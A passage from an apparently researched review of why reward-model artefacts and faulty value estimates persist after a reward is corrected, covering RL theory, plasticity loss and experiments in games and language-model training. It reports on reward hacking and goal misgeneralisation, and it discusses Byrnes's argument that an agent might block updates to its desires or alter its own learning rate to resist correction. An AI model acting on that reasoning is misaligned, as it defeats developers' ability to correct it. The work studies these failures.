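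They also prove that the delay can grow exponentially with H, the number of steps in each attempt. For one family of problems, Q-learning on the agent's own experience can need a number of rounds proportional to (1/γ)^H, and may never converge, even if the network could represent the right values almost perfectly. In their experiments on small problems, the agent had access to every possible transition, so poor exploration could not explain the failures. Error still rose for long periods in the situations that the policy visited most, whereas it fell when they trained the same kind of network directly on true values.

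The proof concerns specially constructed problems, and its bound does not apply to a chatbot with a γ of 1. Kumar and colleagues' result is better read as a limit on the argument that a value estimate won't outlast its reward. Repeatedly receiving less reward than predicted reliably corrects an estimate when the training target is the reward itself, but may not when the target is another estimate.

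### Old rewards in stored data

Many agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past actions and the rewards they earned. If the developers correct the reward model but leave the stored rewards alone, the agent keeps learning from the old bonus. Suppose a fraction f of the artefact answers that the chatbot trains on still carry the old score of 1.3, and the rest carry 0.4. The estimate then settles at

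0.4 + 0.9f

which is above the honest answer's 1.0 whenever f is more than two thirds. A chatbot with a million old artefact answers in its buffer would need to add half a million new ones before the estimate could settle at 1.0, if it draws on all of them equally and discards none.

The remedy is to recalculate the rewards in stored experience. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots from preferences between short clips of behaviour, and relabelled the whole buffer of stored experience each time they updated the reward model. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains a policy and a critic. They describe SAC as not robust to a changing reward because it learns from stored experience. More recently, *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same relabelling after every reward-model update for a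 deep Q-learning agent that controls traffic.

*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an agent performed worse on a simulated walking task when its initial data was not relabelled. The method starts the agent off with a store of poor behaviour and assigns it a reward of zero. In this experiment, the researchers left those zeros in place throughout training. They think performance suffered probably because the bias in the initial labels persisted. The experiment supports the mechanism only indirectly, because the labels were too low, not too high, and the researchers measured the agent's performance, not its value estimates.

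Relabelling changes the rewards immediately but does not change the network. Any bootstrapped target still contains an old estimate, which has to decline as described above. PPO and GRPO avoid most of the problem because they train on fresh attempts and soon discard them. However, developers of language models sometimes reuse a model's earlier outputs as training data, so an artefact can persist after the correction.

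### Networks that can no longer relearn

The calculations above also take for granted that the network can still learn. Neural networks sometimes lose this ability, a condition known as plasticity loss. In their survey, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a new network:

plasticity loss = (error after training on the new task from the current weights) − (error after the same training from fresh weights)

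A positive result means that the network's earlier training now hinders it. Reinforcement learning is prone to this because the policy and the value estimates keep changing, and the training data change with them.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied the influence of an agent's earliest experience. They had a SAC agent collect 100 data points with a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed ordinary training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. No practical system would train so heavily on so little data, but in a milder test, an agent that made nine updates per step also performed poorly. A new agent that started with that agent's stored experience learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, which showed that the data were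 good enough but the earlier agent's network had been unable to learn from them.

Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network to random weights while keeping the replay buffer. Across simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656, and the typical score of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. Performance collapsed after each reset but usually recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the buffer as well seriously harmed performance.

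They observed that when a critic's estimates had diverged to extreme values, ordinary training failed to bring them back to a normal size even after hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas resets did. For a reward-model artefact, though, a reset alone might achieve little, because the new network learns from the old buffer. If the buffer still contains the old bonus, the network will presumably learn to overvalue the artefact again, so developers would need to relabel the stored rewards before the reset.

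Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested Rainbow, a strong variant of deep Q-learning, on larger changes. The agent played a repeating cycle of Atari games, with 20 million frames on each game before the next. It generally did well on its first visit to a game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually reached a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. A network that forgot everything at each change would have done better, because it would have matched its first score on each return.

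The researchers traced part of the problem to the network's units. The agent's prediction error stayed large, but the gradients that should have corrected it shrank with each visit, and the weights changed less and less. Fewer units were active, and the type of unit Rainbow uses passes back no gradient when it is inactive. Replacing each unit with a pair, one of which is active for any nonzero input, largely preserved the network's ability to learn.

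Neither group tested a reward-model artefact. Nikishin and colleagues kept the reward the same throughout, and Abbas and colleagues replaced the whole game. When they instead switched between modes of a single game, a smaller change, Abbas and colleagues found clear plasticity loss in only one of three games. Dropping a bonus for a stock phrase is probably an even smaller change. An agent with severe plasticity loss would also struggle to learn anything new, not just to unlearn the phrase, so its developers would probably notice. Experiments that switch or correct a reward partway through training are a more direct test.

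Researchers also disagree about how much plasticity loss explains. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three control tasks with varying amounts of added noise. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and methods for preserving plasticity helped on the two harder tasks. But in the most difficult noisy settings, agents failed mainly because temporal-difference learning was unstable, not because they gradually lost plasticity. Combining two remedies, resets and layer normalization (a standard way to keep a network's internal signals in a stable range), worked worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 50 remedies and found that general regularization techniques often outperform those designed specifically for plasticity.

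Evidence on language models is thinner. According to *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), earlier studies had left open whether plasticity loss occurs at all in GPT-style models that learn many tasks in succession from realistic text. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) studies the narrower case of models that become hard to improve with reinforcement learning after too much supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Their gradients are large but produce little useful change in the weights, whereas the Atari agents' gradients shrank. The paper proposes blending the model's weights with those of the original base model or resetting selected neurons. If training on a faulty reward had the same effect as excessive fine-tuning, a later correction might fail, but the study did not examine that case.

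### Whether to keep updating

Under all these conditions, continued learning might correct the value estimate, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that it can also cause reward hacking. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) considers a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) with two learning processes. One builds a model of the world. The other, which resembles temporal-difference learning, adjusts what the system wants based on the reward. The longer the second process runs, the more closely the system's desires fit the reward, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, for example, the system may come to want to force people to approve.

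Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. The obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the desires at some point, but the timing is awkward. Suppose the chatbot's estimates start out correct, at 1.0 for the honest answer and 0.4 for the artefact answer, and the reward model then begins to add 0.9 for the stock phrase. With a learning rate of 0.1, the artefact estimate is 0.99 after ten updates and 1.02 after eleven. If the developers halt learning after ten updates, the chatbot permanently prefers the honest answer, but if they halt it after eleven, it permanently prefers the artefact answer, even if they later repair the reward model.

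Byrnes uses "under-sculpting" to mean that a system stops learning from its reward too soon. One danger is that what the system ends up wanting depends on what it happened to learn first, which may come down to details of its training or even to chance. He regards this as the minor danger. The major one is that a desire rests on a concept, such as "human flourishing", that may extend in strange ways to situations nobody foresaw. In a new situation, a system that has stopped learning from its reward can't check its desires the way a person can, by continuing to consult their own moral reactions.

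Byrnes also does not expect early stopping to work the way it often limits overfitting in ordinary machine learning. That would work only if the system learned the intended desire first and the flaws later. He suspects that "don't get caught being misleading" is no more complicated than "don't be misleading", and that a system would learn it sooner because other people's annoyance is a more immediate signal. If so, the desire would be wrong from the beginning.

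An agent might also prevent the updates itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and an agent that understood its own training could similarly avoid situations that would change what it wants. It might even alter its own learning rate. This would help the developers if they like the agent's present desires, but not if they are trying to correct them. Byrnes expects this behavior because an agent with long-term aims will usually achieve less of what it now wants if those aims change. He calls it a very strong default and not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their own desires. Preventing updates in this way would be a deliberate form of the exploration failure described earlier. It requires foresight that the two-answer chatbot lacks, although researchers have tested a much simpler algorithm that screens its own updates.

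Byrnes's argument is about a type of system that nobody has built, and he offers no experiment. He says the distinction between desires and behaviour is clear in that system but "fuzzy and controversial" for language models trained on human feedback. The claim that carries over most easily to other systems is that more updating improves an agent's values if the current reward is better than the one that shaped them, and worsens them otherwise.

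### What a correct value function looks like

It is tempting to describe all this as the value function failing to match the reward function, but the two should not match. Because the reward model scores only finished answers, a value function equal to the reward would be zero until the last token and could not guide the choice of any earlier one. The correct standard is the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

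The temporal-difference error should average zero, so a critic can be accurate even if it gives the prompt a value of 1.03 while the reward there is zero.

That standard makes a common distinction in AI safety precise for systems with a critic. A summary of *My AGI threat model* describes the outer alignment problem as whether the reward function reflects what the designer intends, and the inner alignment problem as whether the value function accurately represents expected reward. The bonus of 0.9 is an outer failure. If the developers remove the bonus and the critic still values the artefact answer at 1.3, that is an inner failure.

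The stuck chatbot fits neither description neatly. Its reward is now correct, and since it always gives the artefact answer, the value of the prompt under its current policy is 0.4. A critic that estimated only V would be right, but the chatbot would keep giving that answer. The only mistake is in the Q-value of an answer that the chatbot never gives. A researcher who checks whether a critic predicts the rewards that a policy receives could therefore miss it.

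Byrnes now prefers to describe goal misgeneralization as what goes wrong when desires fail to update, and reward hacking as what goes wrong when updates make desires worse. This distinction covers a case that the usual definitions leave out, in which a habit begins under a faulty reward and persists after the reward is corrected. Harmful updates start the habit, and it continues because later updates do not happen or do not work.

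### Whether reward becomes the goal

Persistence also depends on what training puts into a policy. If a chatbot wanted reward itself, it would drop the stock phrase as soon as it learned that the phrase no longer earned reward. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training does not generally produce such a system. In his account, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening the computations that led to it. For example, rewarding an agent for putting rubbish in a bin makes it more inclined to recognise rubbish and pick it up, but doesn't thereby make it want to press the button that delivers the reward.

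Turner answers two arguments for the opposite view. The first relies on theorems that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything often enough, and Turner replies that no real agent does, just as a person can avoid addiction by never taking the drug. The second argument is that training selects for high reward. He accepts this, but notes that training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. The same reasoning applies to artefacts. If a reward model rewards a stock phrase, training selects for saying it.

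A later edit limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world, such as PPO. In a follow-up essay, Turner distinguishes seeking the reward signal for its own sake from finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test results into a program. People call both reward hacking, but he thinks almost all the cases observed so far are of the second kind. He has also withdrawn one of his original arguments, that an agent early in training could hardly seek reward because it would not yet have learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

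Others think Turner's claim applies to fewer systems than it seems to. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about how much a system plans. Turner suggests that the deciding factor is probably how much of the system's computation goes to searching through options when it acts. A system that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward comes much closer to having reward as its goal than a policy that repeats the behavior training has strengthened.

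On Turner's account, a policy should keep an artefact for a while after the reward is corrected, because nothing in the policy checks whether the phrase still increases reward. The artefact need not last forever, since further training can weaken it in the same way that earlier training strengthened it. Developers could try to tell the two kinds of system apart by telling the chatbot about the correction without training it further. If the chatbot kept using the phrase, that would be evidence against reward-seeking, provided it understood and believed what it was told. If it stopped, the result would be ambiguous, because a chatbot that simply follows its developers' wishes would also stop.

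## Experiments in games and simulated control

In games and simulated robots, researchers usually know the intended reward, because the program running the game or simulation keeps the true score. They can hide that score from an agent, train the agent on a different signal and see where the signal and the score differ. Many of these agents have an explicit value function, which researchers can read directly.

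### Nine Atari games with a learned reward

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. A deep Q-network chose the actions, so its value estimates determined the policy. A second network, trained on comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long, computed the reward from the screen image. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points, so the learned reward should have come close to the score.

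The agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player. Then, in each of 500 rounds, it played 100,000 steps, the annotator compared some of the new clips, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which covered less than 1% of what the agent had seen. The replay buffer stored no rewards; the agent calculated them with the current reward model whenever it drew a batch, so improvements to the reward model also applied to old experience.

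With this procedure the agents beat pure imitation in most of the games and exceeded human scores in Pong and Enduro. Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on it. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the run they plotted for each of these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score fell sharply.

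With the programmed annotator, the learned reward generally tracked the true score well over stretches of 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. The researchers attribute the failures to badly timed rewards, which an agent can exploit in some games. For example, a reward model might give reward when the character approaches a key instead of when it picks the key up. The total would be correct over a normal game, but an agent could earn extra reward by approaching the key again and again.

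In these experiments, this kind of failure persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially if the annotator made mistakes, but clips of the exploit then appeared among the comparisons and the annotator could mark them down.

That is encouraging evidence about behaviour, but the design made recovery easy. The agent recalculated old rewards, as described above. It also kept the expert's games in its buffer permanently, and an extra training term kept its value estimates for the expert's actions above those for other actions. An agent without these aids might recover more slowly. The study doesn't report Q-values before and after a loophole closed, so we can't tell how long the inflated estimates lasted. The agents trained on frozen rewards were also new, so the experiment compares two ways of training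 rather than one agent before and after a repair.

Continued feedback also doesn't help when annotators prefer the wrong behavior. When human contractors made the comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. More comparisons of the same kind would presumably have taught the reward model the same preferences more precisely.

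### A correct reward and a wrong critic

The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had a correct reward, but its critic learned to value the end of the level rather than the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO on 100,000 different levels, but this variety did not help because the coin was at the end of every level.

To separate the two features, the researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin had no statistically significant effect on the critic's estimates at any stage, whereas a critic that valued the coin would have given higher estimates when one was visible. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate. The end wall was at least as prominent in these maps as the coin, though the researchers accept that the maps alone cannot rule out a small role for the coin.

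The actor made a different mistake from the critic, running through a passable end wall and past the point that the critic valued most. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". Training never penalised either mistake, because episodes ended at the coin. The agent had never been beyond the wall, and moving right had always been a good choice.

The two parts diverged even though they shared most of a network, with separate outputs. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the actor and critic separate networks on Procgen, the set of games that includes CoinRun, and measured what information each network extracted from the screen. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network carried 35% more information about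 which training level was on screen, and the actor's carried 20% less. The actor's network was better for working out which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's was much worse.

They attribute this to the two jobs needing different information. An inspector on an assembly line can decide whether to reject a part by looking at that part alone, but predicting the day's total reward also requires knowing how many parts are still to come. A critic therefore benefits from learning features that the actor can ignore, including features that identify particular training levels. Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic biases the policy's updates in ways that make the critic's predictions easier to learn, and that some extra training objectives improved those predictions but could keep the policy from becoming optimal. Their result is consistent with the CoinRun mismatch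 but doesn't fully explain it, because the CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared a network.

In Keys and Chests, another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. The researchers didn't examine the critic in this game, but the behaviour is what one would expect if the agent had learned to value keys for their own sake during training and still did so when they were no longer scarce.

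### Finding the levels where goals come apart

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This remedy depends on knowing which feature to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find such levels automatically. It relies on regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent actually gets:

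regret(π, level) = max over π′ of V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that the coin is somewhere other than the end in 1% of levels, and that returns run from 0 to 1. An agent that always heads for the end then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training only gets near the optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, it may produce this agent. More generally, the paper proves that if α is the share of levels that separate the two goals and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates, then whenever α ≤ ε, some policy that training would accept pursues the wrong goal after deployment. The theorem does not show that training will find such a policy.

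Minimax regret replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the coin then faces only levels where doing so lowers its return, so good results on other levels no longer mask the loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best possible result against this adversary is also within ε of optimal on any later mix of the same levels.

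In practice the adversary is an algorithm that keeps a pool of high-regret levels and repeatedly trains the agent on them. The researchers tested two versions in three maze games, using PPO. With ordinary training, the agent learned the intended goal only when about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of the games, or 1% in the third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun does not apply generally. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The most advanced combination also made random edits to its levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. With it, the agent learned the intended goal in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

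Outside simple mazes, nobody can calculate that best return, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. The estimate used in practice was the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. In a version of Keys and Chests, the agent seldom did well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimated best return was low and the regret looked small. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also can't select a level that separates the goals if no training level does so, unless its edits can create one.

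Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels, and note that real rewards may be wrong in exactly such rare cases. For the chatbot whose reward model overrates length, the method could make the problem worse. Regret measured with that reward model would be highest on prompts that the chatbot still answered briefly, and the adversary would keep supplying those prompts until the chatbot padded its answers to them too. This inference follows directly from the definition of minimax regret, and it means that the method is a remedy for goal misgeneralization but not for a biased reward. The study measured only the agents' returns, so it does not show whether their critics had learned to value the cheese.

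### Old goals after a new reward

Changing the goal partway through training is closer to a correction. Brown and Young (2026) did this with PPO agents in small mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent trained for 3 million steps to reach an object of one colour and shape, and most then trained for another 3 million steps to reach a second object. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, in 100 episodes for each of 276 object pairs.

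Agents kept preferences from the first training stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the cross. Across two-stage agents trained without distracting objects, features that had appeared only in the first goal still had a much higher preference score than in matched agents that had never trained on them.

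When the two goals shared a feature, the old goal also interfered with learning the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed amount. Suppose that amount is 2 and the values of all features rise equally fast. Training on a red diamond makes red worth 1 and diamond worth 1. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it adds only 1 more, split evenly between red and cross. Red ends at 1.5 and cross at 0.5, while diamond stays at 1. The agent values diamonds twice as much as crosses, although its latest reward was for reaching a red cross.

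The agent never meets an unrewarded diamond in the second stage, so nothing there lowers the value it assigns to diamonds. The same lack of experience kept the two-answer chatbot from revising its estimate for the untried answer. A possible remedy is to include the old object in the second stage as an unrewarded distraction, which adds a term to the model's equations that lowers the object's value.

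The full model, fitted to 298 agents, predicted the preferred object in about 88% of clear-cut pairs, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages reached 87%, so the order seems to matter less than the history as a whole. "Value" here means a preference inferred from behaviour. Brown and Young did not examine the agents' critics, and they trained each agent only once.

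### Screening experience before learning from it

In all these experiments, the agent learns from whatever reward it receives. Under a long-standing proposal called current-utility optimisation, an agent judges any change to its goals by its current goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) argues formally that such an agent will not choose to modify its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents that can change either their future policy or their utility function, and warns that designers who neglect this possibility are likely to give their agents faulty value functions.

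*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets out three conditions for the argument to hold. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function, it must be able to predict how a modification would affect its later behaviour, and the utility function must not favour the modification. An ordinary Q-learning agent doesn't meet these conditions, because it has no model to simulate future scenarios and doesn't predict how an update will change its policy.

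Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, add approximations of the missing parts to standard agents. In their game Box Moving, the agent steps on arrows to move a box up or down and is supposed to move it up. A faulty cell at the bottom pays a bonus of 5, but collecting it repeatedly moves the box down. When the agent first receives the bonus, the method does the following:

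1. It compares the reward with the prediction of a learned reward model. If the two nearly agree, the experience goes straight into the replay buffer. The surprising bonus triggers a check.
2. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, and the other also gets the new experience in every batch.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting positions and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function, which it holds fixed.
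4. It admits the experience to the buffer if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the game.
5. It trains the real agent and its reward model on a batch from the buffer, then continues.

The copy that learned from the bonus heads for the faulty cell. The current reward model has not learned about the bonus, so it gives a low score for moving the box the wrong way, and the experience never enters the buffer.

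The score for a run of n steps is

Ĝ = R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ)

where R is the reward model's prediction and Q is the value estimate at the end of the run. In the four gridworlds, n is 30 and γ is 0.95, so Q has a weight of about 0.21. In two of the simulated robots, n is 1,000 and γ is 0.99, which gives Q a weight of about 0.00004. The value function thus has almost no say in those two tasks, and the reward model does nearly all the judging.

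### Seven tasks with a flaw in the reward

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on double deep Q-learning in gridworlds and on TD3, an actor-critic method, in simulated robots. Each task had a flaw that an agent could exploit:

| Task | Intended aim | Flaw in the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move the box up | A cell at the bottom pays +5 |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach the goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is absent |
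| Tomato Watering | Keep the tomatoes watered | Stepping into a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch makes rocks pay +10 instead of −1 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in a hidden region for 15 steps pays +50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hard impacts at speed trigger a sensor bonus |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | Dipping the front of the body at speed triggers a sensor bonus |

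Over ten runs per task, the standard agents exploited the flaws. Agents with the screening step ended up performing about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Agents that stopped learning after the initial data did much worse on the robot tasks, so the screened agents had kept learning useful things after that point.

It is less clear how much the screening contributed to this. In another comparison, the researchers removed the screening and trained the agent on the frozen initial reward model instead of the observed rewards. That agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The clearest exception was Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs scored below the worst run trained on the true reward. The frozen reward model also failed in Tomato Watering, but the screening step there had a model of the world that the bucket could not distort, and the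 researchers say the comparison can't be made fair. The evidence that screening itself prevents reward hacking therefore comes mostly from one small gridworld.

The success of these frozen reward models contrasts with the Atari results, perhaps because the models learned differently. Opryshko and colleagues fitted theirs directly to numerical rewards in fairly simple tasks, whereas the Atari models had to infer rewards from a few thousand comparisons. Even so, in one Ant run with a frozen reward model, the predicted return was far above anything achievable and true performance collapsed, as with the Atari agents.

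A simpler version of the screening compared the policy before and after a single update, but it did not reliably prevent hacking. One update rarely changes the agent's behaviour. By the time the behaviour changes, the critic has already raised its estimate for the exploit, and both the critic and the reward model rate it highly. Longer forecasts avoid this by predicting how the experience would change the agent's behaviour before the real agent learns from it. They also slow training, which took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

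Opryshko and colleagues also asked whether the usual penalty for departing from a safe policy could have had the same effect. For each gridworld run, they looked for a penalty strength that would rank the best policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found no such strength for any of the ten runs. In Box Moving, they found one for at most six runs. In Absent Supervisor, they found a suitable strength for every run with one method of converting Q-values into a policy, but for only about half the runs with another method.

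### What the starting data has to provide

The method needs initial experience that contains no reward hacking. Without any, it did no better than the standard agent, because the reward model had no standard for identifying the bonus as an anomaly. In Box Moving, some runs avoided hacking after as few as 100 training steps on a safe version of the game, and all did after 300, mostly before they had learned to play the safe version well. For the robots, random movements were enough, since they almost never trigger the bonus.

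The method caught exploits less consistently when the researchers increased the number of supervisors on screen from one to ten. This changed the appearance of the environment but not the task, yet the reward model's predictions became inaccurate. Most of the tests used the true simulator to run the two copies. The researchers tried a learned model of the environment only in Box Moving, where it worked just as well.

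A short proof states what accurate scores would guarantee. Let J(π) be a policy's true expected return under the intended reward, and let Ĵ(π) be the score the method gives it. Assume that every score is within ε of the truth:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε

The method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because one copy's score can be too high by up to ε while the other's is too low by up to ε. Suppose ε is 1 and the copy that ignored the experience truly earns 10. Its score is then at least 9. If the other copy truly earns less than 8, its score is below 9, and the method rejects the experience.

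The size of ε depends on the largest error in the reward model, ε_R, and the largest error in the value function, ε_Q:

ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

With the gridworld settings, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. Even with a perfect value function, a reward model that is wrong by up to 0.1 could therefore let through an experience that lowers the return by about 3.1 points, where returns cannot exceed 20. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the same estimator scores both copies and many of its errors should cancel. But the guarantee covers only one decision at a time and does not limit the combined loss from thousands of accepted experiences.

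Both errors are also measured against the intended reward, so the proof assumes the agent already has a nearly correct idea of what the designers want. The clean starting data is meant to make that assumption reasonable.

### Whether the same rule could block a correction

The rule might protect the agent's estimates just as well when they are already wrong. This is an inference from the algorithm. None of the experiments tested it, because they all started from clean data and none corrected a reward partway through.

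Suppose the chatbot that estimates 1.3 for the artefact answer and 1.0 for the honest one has a reward model that has learned the same scores. The developers remove the bonus, so the next artefact answer earns 0.4, which is far enough from the prediction to trigger a check. If the buffer holds no other artefact answers, the copy that trains on the new score soon lowers its estimate below 1.0 and switches to the honest answer. The other copy keeps giving the artefact answer. The old reward model scores the honest answer at 1.0 and the artefact answer at 1.3, so the method discards the correction. The same thing happens the next time, and the estimate stays at 1.3.

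A buffer full of old artefact answers lets the agent's estimate fall, but the agent still ends up preferring the artefact answer. Each training batch in the gridworld experiments had 32 stored experiences, plus the new one. If all 32 are artefact answers with the old score, the copy's estimate settles at (32 × 1.3 + 0.4)/33, or about 1.27. That copy still prefers the artefact answer, so the two copies tie, and the method accepts ties. Corrected scores then build up in the buffer and the real agent's estimate falls. When it reaches about 1.02, one more corrected score is enough to make the copy prefer the honest answer. But the reward model, which has also fallen to about 1.02, still rates the honest answer slightly below the artefact answer, so the method rejects the experience and the estimate stops falling just before the agent's behaviour would change.

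Neither outcome breaks the guarantee, which covers only improvements larger than 2ε. A badly corrupted estimate makes 2ε large. At the start, the score for the artefact answer is wrong by 0.9, so 2ε is at least 1.8, and switching to the honest answer would gain only 0.6.

Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that "miscalibrated initial evaluators can entrench bad preferences". They give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the track. If the reward model had already learned to value the boosts, their method would not reject experience that led to this behaviour.

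Steven Byrnes expected agents with long-term aims to avoid updates to their desires. Here the agent needs no such foresight to resist correction, because the designers wrote the resistance into the training loop. Developers can bypass the check by recalculating the stored rewards, because the method screens only new experience. In the example, the estimate for the artefact answer would then fall to 0.4. If the forecasts were too short to change either copy's behaviour, the copies would tie and the method would accept the correction, but it would accept new exploits for the same reason.

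## Experiments with value networks in language-model training

The clearest evidence that a faulty critic can change a language model's behaviour comes from an experiment with a reliable reward. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, on competition mathematics. "Long-CoT" means long chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A program checked only the final answer and gave 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so the reward gave no evident advantage to short responses. Yet the model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and it solved fewer problems from the AIME, an American school competition.

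Yuan and colleagues traced the failure to the critic's initial weights. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, since both networks take text as input and output a single number. In this experiment the reward model supplied none of the reward, but the way it scored text still influenced the policy through the critic.

### How a copied reward model shortens answers

A reward model learns to score an answer at its end marker. It also outputs a number at every earlier token, but nothing in its training makes those numbers meaningful. Yuan and colleagues found that the numbers were lower for earlier tokens, which they attribute to the text being less complete. For a problem that the language model will solve, a critic's estimate should be high from the first token.

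Suppose a chatbot is asked for 17 + 25 and always answers correctly, sometimes with "17 + 25 = 42" and sometimes with just "42". Every answer earns 1.0, so the correct value is 1.0 throughout and every correct advantage is zero. Now suppose that the copied critic starts at 0 and adds 0.2 for each token of the longer answer. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantages are:

| Token | Estimate before it | Estimate after it | Temporal-difference error | Advantage |
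|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.90 |
| + | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.74 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.57 |
| = | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.39 |
| 42 | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 0.20 |
| End marker | 1.0 | Reward of 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Each token makes the text look more complete, so it produces a positive error. Early tokens are followed by more of these errors, so their advantages are larger. Yuan and colleagues plotted the same pattern in their training run, with the largest upward bias on the earliest tokens.

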